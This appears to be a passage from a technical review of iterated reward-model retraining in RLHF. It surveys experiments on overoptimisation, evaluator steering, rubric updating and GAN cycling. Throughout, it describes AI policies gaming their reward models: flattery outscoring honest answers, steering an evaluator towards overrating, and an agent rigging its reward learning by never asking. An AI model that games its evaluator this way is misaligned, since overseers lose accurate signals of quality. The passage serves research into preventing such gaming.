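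Gauthier and colleagues checked their strong-convexity assumption at 81 points in the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at every one. The exact formula then loses its intended meaning, because the parameters may not be at a minimum. Even so, the corrections with and without H pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports omitting H in that simulation. It provides little evidence about replacing ḡ, because the simulated policy's answers were nearly identical at any one time, so their average gradient was close to each answer's own. A language model responding to many different prompts could have an average gradient very different from those of its individual answers.

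The relaxed correction also gives the policy direct access to true quality. Writing k for γ‖∇r‖², the corrected score is

r − k(r − U) = (1 − k)r + kU

At k = 1, the policy trains on true utility instead of the reward model's score. In the 50-feature simulation, γ was 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² was 12 at the best answer, so k was 1.2 there. Near the optimum, the "foresighted" policy was therefore training almost entirely on true utility, which it was supposed to find. Its success is weak evidence that foresight itself helps. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary policy the same information about true utility.

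### The language model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the relaxed and lookahead forms on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The reward model was DeBERTa, a pretrained network, and they trained only its head, the last layer, which turns internal features into a score. A frozen copy of the Llama model served as the preference oracle in place of human raters, rating answers by the probability it assigned to their wording.

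Training ran for 500 iterations. In each one, the policy wrote eight short answers to a single prompt, and the method under test chose one of them. Standard training chose the answer with the highest score, while the FPO versions added their correction before choosing. The policy then trained to imitate the chosen answer, and the reward model trained on the oracle's comparison of that answer with one the oracle had written.

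The researchers then gave the trained models all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers that were not labeled by method.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
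| Relaxed FPO against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed form's advantage is clear, but it used the oracle on all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas standard training used the oracle only to label the answer already chosen. The lookahead form is a fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. The one-sided test gives p = 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so the test accounts for variation between questions but not between runs.

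It isn't obvious why consulting this oracle should make answers more truthful, since the oracle measured probability, not truth. The relaxed correction may have limited the damage from training by keeping the policy close to the original Llama model's most probable answers. A comparison with the untrained model would have helped test this, but the experiment didn't include one. Refusals may also have contributed, because the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods. The relaxed model declined to answer in four of the ten printed examples, including two that the standard model had answered correctly.

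The lookahead estimate measured roughly what it was meant to. Its sign matched that of the reward model's actual error in 93 percent of cases, and in over 99 percent of cases with larger errors. Using it led to a different answer than standard selection would have picked in 45 percent of iterations. The gain was small even though the estimate was so accurate, which suggests that much of the relaxed form's advantage came from the oracle's extra information.

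### What the correction does when raters are wrong

In these experiments, the oracle's opinion counted as true utility by definition. With human feedback, the only available value for U is a rater's label. The formula for the corrected score implies that the correction then moves scores towards the labels, whether or not the labels are right, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

Suppose k = 1/2 and consider three answers with made-up values.

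| Answer | True quality | Raters' label | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Flattery | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Honest correction of the user | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The correction halves the error on the rambling answer, where the raters are right. Flattery and honesty begin with equal scores, and the correction puts flattery ahead. The correction acts only on one of the two kinds of error from the first section, the gap between the score and the raters' opinion. If the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, r equals U and the correction is zero, even if the raters judge badly.

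Gauthier and colleagues suggest that sycophancy results from the policy steering the reward model into overrating some answers. Their mechanism could explain flattery that raters dislike on reflection and would mark down. It can't explain the case Shapira and colleagues analysed, in which the reward model is right about what raters prefer.

### Correcting the evaluator or steering it

Gauthier and colleagues call the foresighted policy self-correcting because it avoids answers that the reward model overrates. But they also note that the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. Both effects are possible because F rewards a high average score after retraining, and the policy might raise that average by giving better answers or by producing a reward model that gives higher scores.

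If the reward model is trained with squared error and can add the same constant to every score without penalty, the policy can't gain by steering it. At the reward model's best fit, its average error on the policy's answers must be zero, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The average score therefore equals the average label, so a foresighted policy maximises the raters' average opinion minus the KL penalty. This is an inference from the formulas, and it doesn't require a convex loss or a large reward model.

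Comparisons don't offer this protection. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry reward changes no prediction, so the average score need not reflect the raters' opinion. Suppose the reference answer is always 100 words long, and raters prefer a 200-word answer to it 73 percent of the time and a 300-word answer 77 percent of the time. The reward model again gives w points per hundred words. If the policy always writes 200 words, the best fit is w = 1 and its answers score 2. If it always writes 300, the best fit is w = 0.6 and its answers score 1.8. Ignoring the KL penalty, a foresighted policy would write 200 words, even though raters favor 300-word answers more often, because shorter answers lead to a larger w. An ordinary policy would write 300 words, since longer answers score higher whenever w is positive. Subtracting the reference answer's score would remove this incentive here, because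 200-word answers would then score 1 and 300-word answers 1.2.

The relaxed form is less exposed to this problem. The exact correction favors answers that raise the scores of everything the policy writes, while the relaxed one depends only on the answer's own score. With squared error, the relaxed correction always penalizes overrated answers and favors underrated ones. So it approximates foresight with less computation and also removes some of the incentive to steer the evaluator. With comparisons, however, it can favor an overrated answer. In the length example, it would do so if the answer was shorter than the reference, because correcting the comparison raises w and with it the answer's own score.

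In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the same conflict in agents that know how they will learn their reward. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends and would find it easier to succeed in banking than in medicine. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can secure the easier goal by asking the mother.

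They also trained agents in a small grid world based on this example. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent could learn to anticipate this. Asking would have committed it to the harder goal, which could earn at most 0.9 points. By never asking, it stayed formally undecided and collected the banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1. The agent raised its nominal score by preventing its evaluator from learning. The learning process in the length example above is riggable in the same sense, since the policy's choice of length determines how the next reward model values length.

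Whether the result is correction or steering therefore depends on how closely the learned score is tied to something the policy can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues propose learning the reward that the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. In feedback training, this would mean fitting the reward model only to answers from a reference policy. The current policy could then no longer steer the reward model, but the reward model would also miss the judgments of the current policy's new tricks that retraining is meant to provide.

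### The case for short-sighted training

Some safety researchers think a learner is safer if it is indifferent to its future feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) considers an assistant that could change its users' preferences to make them easier to please. If users rate each action separately, the reward for an action doesn't depend on how it later changes their preferences, so training doesn't favor such changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a related distinction for agents whose rewards depend on their beliefs. Under some conditions, such an agent may have reason to prevent later changes to its model of the world if it plans for them, but not if it ignores them.

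Restoring the steering term removes some of this protection. In Gauthier and colleagues' setting, the policy can affect which answers raters see but not how they judge them. With real people, a policy that optimised over several rounds could also gain by changing its raters' standards, and those changes would affect the average label that constrained the score in the squared-error case.

A learner can also stop being short-sighted without any change to its loss function. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built tests in which a learner could improve its later results by changing its own future data. In one, a deliberately wrong prediction of one quantity made another quantity easier to predict at the next step. Learners given ordinary gradient training didn't exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which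 runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, and the learners often did. In a simulated news feed, population-based training also made recommenders shift users' interests earlier, faster and further.

The same could happen in iterated feedback training if developers compared several policies after a few rounds of retraining and kept those with the highest scores. Each policy's own training would still ignore its effect on the evaluator, but the selection would favor policies that had happened to make their evaluators give higher scores. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

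A policy that ignores later rounds can still have an incentive to tamper with its feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, show that this happens when an action can corrupt the feedback on that same action. Their solution is to choose the action that receives feedback separately from the action the agent takes. They prove that this removes the incentive if tampering affects all feedback equally. This method would be hard to apply to a persuasive answer, because the rater has to read the answer to judge it.

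### Other two-level formulations

Other researchers have written feedback training as a two-level problem without reaching the same correction. STA-RLHF, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024), also treats the policy as leader. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it updates the two levels with a nested gradient method but doesn't work out the effective reward. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) rewrites the original procedure of Christiano and colleagues as a two-level problem.

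Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, put reward learning on the upper level and the policy below it. The upper level chooses the reward model that best predicts raters' comparisons of the answers that its own optimal policy would write. To avoid computing H, they use the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem in reverse:

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

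The policy π then determines the reward, and the two levels become one objective for the policy alone. Its gradient also has two parts. One is the gradient used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other accounts for how a change in the policy alters which answers raters compare.

This second part resembles the steering term, but the leader's objective is now accurate prediction instead of high scores. The term should therefore favor pairs of answers whose comparison is easy to predict. Ding and colleagues interpret it as encouraging the policy to produce very different answers, which helps exploration. The two readings are compatible because raters' choices are easiest to predict when two answers differ greatly, though neither answer in such a pair is necessarily good.

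With Llama-3 8B, an AI judge chose the DPO-trained model's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 39 percent of the time. SAIL raised this to 50 percent when the policy labeled its own new answer pairs, and to 47 percent when a separate reward model labeled them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra gradient term, because SAIL also trained on new answers while DPO used only the fixed dataset. In tests on a smaller model, the self-labeling version became unstable when more than 30 percent of its data were new.

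Two later methods allow for faulty labels. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces SAIL's objective with its worst value over all preference oracles within a set distance of the assumed one. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, keep the policy as leader and make the follower a worst-case distribution of preferences within a similar limit. Their guarantee bounds the policy's loss in proportion to that limit. This protects against label errors within the limit, but developers have to choose the limit without knowing how far their raters' judgments are from true quality.

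## Does repeated retraining reduce gaming of the reward model?

In the most direct test so far, ordinary retraining narrowed the gap between a reward model's score and true quality but did not close it. Wolf and colleagues ran the retraining loop for four rounds without correction for foresight, and the result depended heavily on where the policy started each round. Other researchers have updated the evaluator every few training steps instead, and one of their experiments still collapsed.

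### Four rounds against a gold evaluator

The setup follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models and data. A gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters replaces human raters. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the reward models that learn from the gold evaluator have 70 million or 160 million.

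In each round, the researchers had the gold evaluator compare two of the current policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Every 300 steps of policy training, they scored the policy with both evaluators on 2,000 instructions it hadn't seen. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

A configuration combines three choices:

- **Data.** The reward model trains on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on the pooled comparisons from all rounds, or on a sample from all rounds that keeps the total at 1,000.
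- **Reward model.** The policy trains against the newest reward model, the average score of all reward models so far, the lowest of their scores, or a single network with their average weights.
- **Starting policy.** Each round starts from the original policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from a mixture of the weights with which the previous round began and ended.

The researchers tracked progress over the rounds most closely in the setup that pooled data and restarted from the original policy. With each round, the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence from the original, and the reward model's score moved closer to the gold score. The gains became small after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

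Averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because training moves the policy towards them. The researchers therefore also compared the full distributions of the two scores, rescaled to the same mean and variance. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of answers the reward model had trained on, then diverged again as the policy moved past them. This happened in all four rounds, though fastest in the first, so later rounds reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

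### Why pooled data did best

Training the reward model on pooled data gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's gold score became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept positive scores regardless of the reward model's training data.

A reward model trained only on the newest round had 1,000 comparisons in round four, the same number as in round one, yet it led to much better policies. A larger training set can't explain that improvement, so it probably comes from judging the trained policy's answers instead of the original policy's. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all four rounds, about three quarters of them from earlier rounds, did only slightly better than using the newest round. Pooling all 4,000 comparisons did clearly better.

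Most of the advantage of pooling therefore came from the amount of data. In theory, pooling should also help because a record of old tactics makes them less likely to return. The sampled data contained such a record, but it helped little. With only about 250 comparisons from each round, the sample may have been too small to test the idea properly.

The first reward model also had little training data. Coste and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, more than ten times what the pooled reward models had by round four. Part of the improvement since round one may just reflect how poor the first reward model was. Comparing these results with a single round that used 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would show how much iteration adds for the same number of labels.

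Combining reward models was less useful than combining data. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all past reward models did no better than using the newest one. At 160 million, training against the average or lowest score came close to the results of pooled data by round four. Averaging the scores would complete the analogy with fictitious play, but its benefit evidently depends on how good the individual reward models are.

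Coste and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining reward models within a single round. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores, so an answer needed a high score from every model. When a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, this method prevented overoptimisation with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced the policy's final gold score.

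### Restarting the policy

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted the policy improved every round.

The researchers attribute the failure partly to a loss of entropy. After long training, a policy's answers vary so little that reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reinforce, even if the new reward model would score other answers higher. The KL penalty doesn't pull the policy back to the original, because it measures divergence from the policy at the start of each round, so drift can accumulate across rounds.

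Mixing the starting and final weights of the previous round worked better than continuing from the final weights alone. Average gold scores rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimised runs still didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping each round early if the policy won't be reset before the next one.

With restarts, the final policy trains only against the last reward model, and the earlier policies serve only to produce answers for comparison. Neither bad habits nor useful progress from earlier rounds can carry over in the policy's weights. Because restarting discards that progress, Wolf and colleagues suggest that mixing weights might eventually outperform it given more rounds, but four rounds were too few to find out.

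### What an unchanging gold evaluator leaves out

The gold score is a single number that can rise while the policy replaces one tactic with another, so measuring cycles would require tracking how often each tactic appears in each round. Four rounds may also be too few to show a cycle. In the inspection game with pooled data, the policy did not return to inventing sources until round 5.

A gold evaluator also can't represent a rater who is fooled, because the experiment treats its judgments as true quality. The experiment therefore covers only the reward model's errors in predicting the rater's judgments. If the gold evaluator overrates flattery, a policy that flatters more will appear to have improved. A later section covers retraining when raters share a bias that is tied to quality.

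The setup also limited answers to 256 tokens, or about 200 words, so the policy could not game the reward model with very long, rambling answers. The gold evaluator used the same standards in every round, whereas people may change theirs as they get used to a model's answers.

### A rule checker as the source of new labels

Human judgments are too slow to collect at every training step. For mathematics problems with known answers, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) generates new training pairs for the reward model automatically.

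A program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. On a test set, 96 percent of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 37 percent of all correct solutions, often because of unusual formatting. Its acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections. The reward model, which also sees the reference answer, handles unusual formats better but is easier to exploit.

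In each training step, the policy first writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates on those scores. Then the researchers pick one solution that the program accepts and have an assistant model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. Once the program rejects the rewritten version, the reward model trains to score the correct solution higher.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small policies.

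| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The 38.9 figure may be too high, since the five scores printed for that policy average 29.2, but the policy collapsed either way. Around step 120, its training reward jumped to almost 1 while its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58 percent to below 52. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. These benchmarks have known answers, so they measure success independently of the reward model.

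Accuracy on a standard benchmark for verifiers would not have predicted the difference. The fixed reward model judged 89.4 percent of solutions correctly, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout training. The benchmark measures accuracy on other models' solutions, whereas training pushes the policy toward solutions that its own reward model misjudges.

However, the rule checker alone scored only about half a point below Cooper, so most of Cooper's advantage over the fixed reward model was available without any reward model. It is also unclear how updating the reward model stopped the policy from gaming it. The wrong solutions in the training pairs come from the assistant, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong answers, including those that fooled it. Hong and colleagues argue that the reward model's decision boundary adapts as the policy changes. Updating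 the reward model on correct solutions from an old policy would test whether the solutions need to come from the current policy.

### Rubrics rewritten during training

Research reports and stories have no reference answer, so an AI judge usually marks them against a rubric. For these tasks, the training score is a particularly poor guide to progress. In every run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training score peaked at or near the end, even when training used a weaker grader and a separate panel of judges saw quality decline. The paper offers a warning sign that needs no outside judge, based on how much the policy's response probabilities change when the rubric is added to its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

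*DR Tulu* updates its rubrics at every step. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. During training, the same model reads several of the policy's answers with their search results. It writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the existing rubric misses, and negative criteria for undesirable habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

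The new information comes from the web searches and from comparing several answers at once, and a policy has neither when it writes a single answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. People wrote or checked the rubrics for those benchmarks, so the test is largely independent of the training loop. But the increase reflects the reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much rewriting the rubrics contributed.

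The way DR Tulu discards criteria could let old tactics return. It keeps the criteria on which the current answers differ most and removes any on which they all score the same. If a criterion that penalizes copying works so well that no answer copies any more, all the answers score the same on it and it is removed. The initial criteria remain, and the language model can write the criterion again if copying returns, but the policy might be rewarded for copying in the meantime. Each question has its own criteria, so the criterion would probably not disappear from every question at once.

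Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that adding new criteria isn't enough, because the scoring method may also be at fault. For example, an essay with invented statistics can keep a high score after the rubric gains a criterion for evidence, if that criterion is one of many. A separate deduction for invented statistics would be harder to offset with marks from other criteria. Their system can therefore change the criteria, how each one is scored, and how the scores are combined.

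Every five training steps, a language model acting as designer looks for faults in recent answers and their scores. It proposes several changes to the scoring system, and the procedure tests each changed version on the same answers. A new version replaces the old one only if it corrects the fault and still scores good answers properly. The process uses no human labels, so all new supervision comes from the designer's assessment of the answers.

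Li and colleagues compared this method with others on writing and role-play, using the same 4-billion-parameter policy and the same training judge throughout. Three different AI judges graded the final quality. A separate blind audit counted the answers that showed any form of gaming on a list written before the comparison.

| Method | Writing quality | Writing answers with gaming | Role-play quality | Role-play answers with gaming |
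|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics from pairs of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

On writing tasks, adding criteria reduced gaming compared with fixed rubrics, but the policy still gamed more than the untrained policy. In role-play, adding criteria led to more gaming than either kind of fixed rubric. This may be an unfavorable test of DR Tulu's method, which, according to Li and colleagues, takes its new criteria from the policy's answers. Web searches can check a claim in a research report but offer little help in judging a fictional character's dialogue.

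EvoRS was the only method that reduced gaming below the starting level. The auditors' categories were hidden from the designer, which makes this result more convincing than a lower training penalty. The quality scores are less independent, because the three outside judges are also language models and could share biases with the judge used in training. The differences in quality scores are also small on writing tasks.

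Li and colleagues tested two variants that help explain the result. When the designer could change only the criteria, quality fell to 56.6 in writing and 61.2 in role-play. When they used the final scoring system from a full run unchanged from the start, quality was 56.3 and 60.6. The final scoring system was therefore much less useful when it stopped adapting, even though it included every repair the designer had kept.

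### A video model that collapsed despite retraining

The clearest failure of a retrained evaluator comes from *CORE*, in which Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring network attached to a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. The network scores videos before the generator has finished producing them, which saves computation but gives the generator a very direct way to exploit the network's errors.

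When the scoring network was held fixed, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, but the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68 to 28 percent and image quality declined. By step 500, the network was scoring generated videos well above real ones.

The researchers then retrained the network continually on the generator's newest videos. This seemed to work at first. The share of moving videos rose to between 84 and 90 percent, depending on the learning rate, but then fell to between 17 and 19 percent. The generator had begun to make nearly static videos, which are consistent from frame to frame. Four of the researchers' six quality measures rose while the share of moving videos fell.

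CORE retrains the scoring network in the same way but changes the generator's training objective. In the runs that collapsed, the target was a fixed score of 0.9, which the generator never reached, so every step pushed it to score higher. In CORE, the target is the score of a preferred existing video for the same prompt, and the pressure to score higher stops once the generated video matches it, which happened on 44 percent of steps. A second term keeps the generated video's internal features close to those of the existing video.

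The network learns from an existing set of video pairs in which one video is labeled better. It is trained to score the better video above both the worse one and the generator's latest attempt. Without the worse video, it would compare only real videos with generated ones, and could learn to recognise real footage instead of good footage. Nobody has to judge the new videos, but the generator's attempt always counts as worse than the better video, even when it isn't. The golden answers in adversarial preference optimisation create the same problem.

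At step 600, 87 percent of CORE's videos had noticeable motion, and it averaged 84.1 over the six measures, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. These measures come from VBench, an automated test not used in training. The size of the gain is uncertain, since an appendix lists two runs of the same kind that averaged 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step. The evidence that CORE avoids the early collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves overall quality. But even the stability result covers a limited period, because the slower of the two collapsing runs still had motion in 78 percent of its videos at step 400 and reached its low point only at step 750.

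### When the policy is its own critic

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable solutions. According to Kimi, the company's product site, the critic scores answers using rubrics and is updated with verified results from the policy's current answers to checkable tasks, such as mathematics and coding. According to *Kimi K2*, Nain's summary of the technical report, Moonshot first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data.

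The fresh supervision therefore comes from problems with known outcomes, although the critic is mainly used to judge problems without them. A critic that learns to reject confident but wrong proofs could plausibly also become less likely to reward confident but empty reports. Moonshot's general benchmark results don't test this. K2's score of 53.7 on LiveCodeBench v6, for example, measures the finished model's coding. Testing the critic would require training a second policy with a frozen critic and having people compare the two policies' reports.

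A critic without such outside results has performed worse. *RLVP* (2026) uses the policy itself as a critic to detect steps that break a rule, and compares it with a program that checks the same rule. In a test where every attempt at the task failed, training with the program worked for every random seed, while training with the critic had no effect. The critic found every violation the program found, but it also raised false alarms about 6 percent of the time. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the cause was the false alarms, not the critic changing along with the policy.

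Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from URPO, which combines the policy and the reward model in one network. Its self-generated signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and it still needed human preference data. Updating an evaluator more often helps only if the updates add new information.

### Why the gap narrowed instead of widening

The narrowing gap may not contradict the prediction of alignment collapse, because Gauthier and colleagues simulated collapse under different conditions. Their policy continued from one update to the next, and their small reward model trained on only the 50 most recent answers, which were nearly identical. Wolf and colleagues' reward models had 1,000 comparisons covering 1,000 different instructions even when they trained on only the newest data. This may be why the gap still narrowed in that case, though more slowly than with pooled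 data.

Restarting the policy removed another condition for collapse, because its drift could not carry over into the next round. The runs that continued from the previous policy came closest to the predicted failure, but the mechanism looks different. In the simulation, the policy kept moving on to new overrated answers, whereas the policies in these runs seem to have become too uniform to move away from their old ones.

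Larger reward models helped in both experiments. Widening the simulated reward model largely eliminated the collapse, and moving from 70 million to 160 million parameters improved Wolf and colleagues' results, particularly when they combined several reward models. A small network may not be able to correct one error without creating another, however much data it has. The simulated policy took thousands of updates to collapse, so four successful rounds don't rule out a slower failure.

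The video experiment comes closest to alignment collapse in a large network. Su and colleagues never restarted the generator, and they trained a small scoring network on its latest output. They updated the scoring network up to ten times for every generator step, but it still failed until they limited what the generator could gain. Frequent retraining therefore does not remove the need to limit optimisation.

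In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with restarts, training the original policy against the final reward model, held fixed, gave the best results, but EvoRS's final scoring system did badly when used the same way. The difference may arise because the pooled reward model still trained on comparisons from every earlier round, whereas EvoRS tested each revision only on recent answers, so its final version may have suited only the kind of policy that existed by then. Testing EvoRS's revisions on answers from every stage of training, then restarting the policy, would show whether this is the reason.

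## Do other trained contests between a generator and a judge cycle?

Other pairs of networks have trained against each other for longer than the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran. Image generators and their judges often cycled until researchers found ways to reduce the cycling. Go programs trained against an attacker for nine rounds could still defend against old attacks but lost to new versions of those attacks.

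### Image generators that return to old fakes

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator and the discriminator that judges its images usually take turns training, switching every few gradient steps, so one run contains thousands of short rounds.

The simplest demonstration uses points on a plane instead of images. The real points form eight clusters in a circle, and the generator should learn to cover all eight. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows a generator that puts all its points near one cluster. When the discriminator learns to reject points there, the generator moves to another cluster, and it eventually returns to the first. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) found that their generator went round the circle indefinitely. The discriminator at step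 3,500 accepted the fake points that the generator had produced at step 3,000.

Both papers identify catastrophic forgetting as the cause, in which a network loses an old skill while training on something new. A standard discriminator trains only on the generator's newest output, so nothing preserves its ability to recognise earlier fakes. To measure this forgetting, Liang and colleagues collected 70,000 fake handwritten digits at each of several points in a training run, then trained a fresh discriminator on these sets in order. Its accuracy on each set dropped steeply after it trained on the next.

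The learners in the recurrence theorem cycle even though they keep a running total of all past payoffs, so their cycling has a different cause from forgetting. A GAN can have both problems, and a better memory fixes only the forgetting.

How much the discriminator forgets also varies with the networks and the data. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's ten runs on handwritten digits, the generated images kept changing from one shape to another, and the discriminator's preferences near real images reversed between steps 100,000 and 200,000. With a convolutional network and photographs of faces, the discriminator forgot less and the generator produced recognisable faces.

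### Memory, averaging and friction

The most direct remedy is to keep training the discriminator on old fakes, which is the GAN version of pooled data. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a network that makes computer-generated images look more realistic. Half of the refined images in each discriminator batch come from the current network and half from a buffer of its earlier output. This is meant to stop the network from reintroducing flaws that the discriminator no longer detects.

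Liang and colleagues instead changed the discriminator's training objective. Historical averaging penalises the discriminator for moving its weights away from their running average. Elastic weight consolidation applies a similar penalty, mostly to the weights that mattered most for recognising earlier fakes. Liang and colleagues compared both penalties with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. The table gives results on the eight clusters after 25,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The score measures quality and variety, and real data would get about 7.87.

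| Discriminator | Score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.76 | 2.02 |
| Historical averaging | 7.31 | 0.16 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, best setting | 7.67 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of memory made the outcome much more consistent on this toy problem, but the gains from elastic weight consolidation were smaller on real images.

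Averaging the generator leaves the contest itself alone. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, kept a separate copy of the generator whose weights followed

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

In the xy game, with β = 0.999 and a cycle lasting about six units of time, the averaged player still circles, but its swings are about a thousandth of the original size. On real image datasets, the averaged generators consistently produced better images. Averaging also improved several methods meant to make training converge, including optimistic updates. Yazıcı and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that those methods were still cycling. A plain average over a long run sometimes made results worse, because it included weights from too early in training.

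The remedy that has lasted is a form of friction. It penalises the discriminator if a tiny change to an image would change its score sharply. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) works out the effect in a toy GAN with one parameter on each side. Near the equilibrium, two numbers describe the motion:

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

Here γ is the strength of the penalty and f′(0) is the slope of the loss function at zero, which is 1/2 for the usual loss. The real part of λ is the rate at which swings grow or shrink, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. Without the penalty, the real part is zero and the generator and judge circle forever. With γ = 0.2, λ is about −0.1 ± 0.49i, so the swings shrink to 28 percent of their size with each full turn.

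This guarantee holds only near the equilibrium, and training starts far from it. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty on images that fall into 1,000 types. Training diverged early when the penalty applied only to real images, because the discriminator's slope on generated images was left unchecked. Applying it to both real and generated images made training stable. With the usual loss, the generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 types. With a loss that compares each generated image with a real one, it produced all 1,000. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, that loss depends on the gap between two scores. A simplified network trained with it produced better faces than StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) still applies the penalty to both real and generated images, computing it on a quarter of the samples in each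 batch.

### Scoring every generator against every judge

The score from a single round doesn't show whether training is making progress or cycling. A generator that fools the current discriminator may have improved, or it may be producing fakes that an earlier discriminator would have caught.

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues proposed a tournament to measure generators' progress. They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one run and tested every generator against every discriminator. Each match also included real images, so a discriminator couldn't win by calling everything fake. A generator's average success against all 20 discriminators tracked its progress about as well as a standard outside measure.

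The same test works for policies and reward models. Suppose policy 1 trains against reward model 1, reward model 2 trains on policy 1's answers, and so on. Raw rewards from different models aren't comparable, so each cell in the made-up tables below gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge ranks the policy's answer above a fixed reference answer. The outside judge is not used in training.

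**Steady progress**

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Policy 2 | 82 | 75 | 62 | 61 |
| Policy 3 | 83 | 78 | 74 | 70 |

Scores rise from top to bottom in every column, including the outside judge's. The diagonal, which pairs each policy with the reward model it trained against, falls from 80 to 74 because later reward models overrate their policies less, by 4 points in the last round compared with 28 in the first. Someone who saw only these training scores might think the policies were getting worse.

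**Rotation**

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
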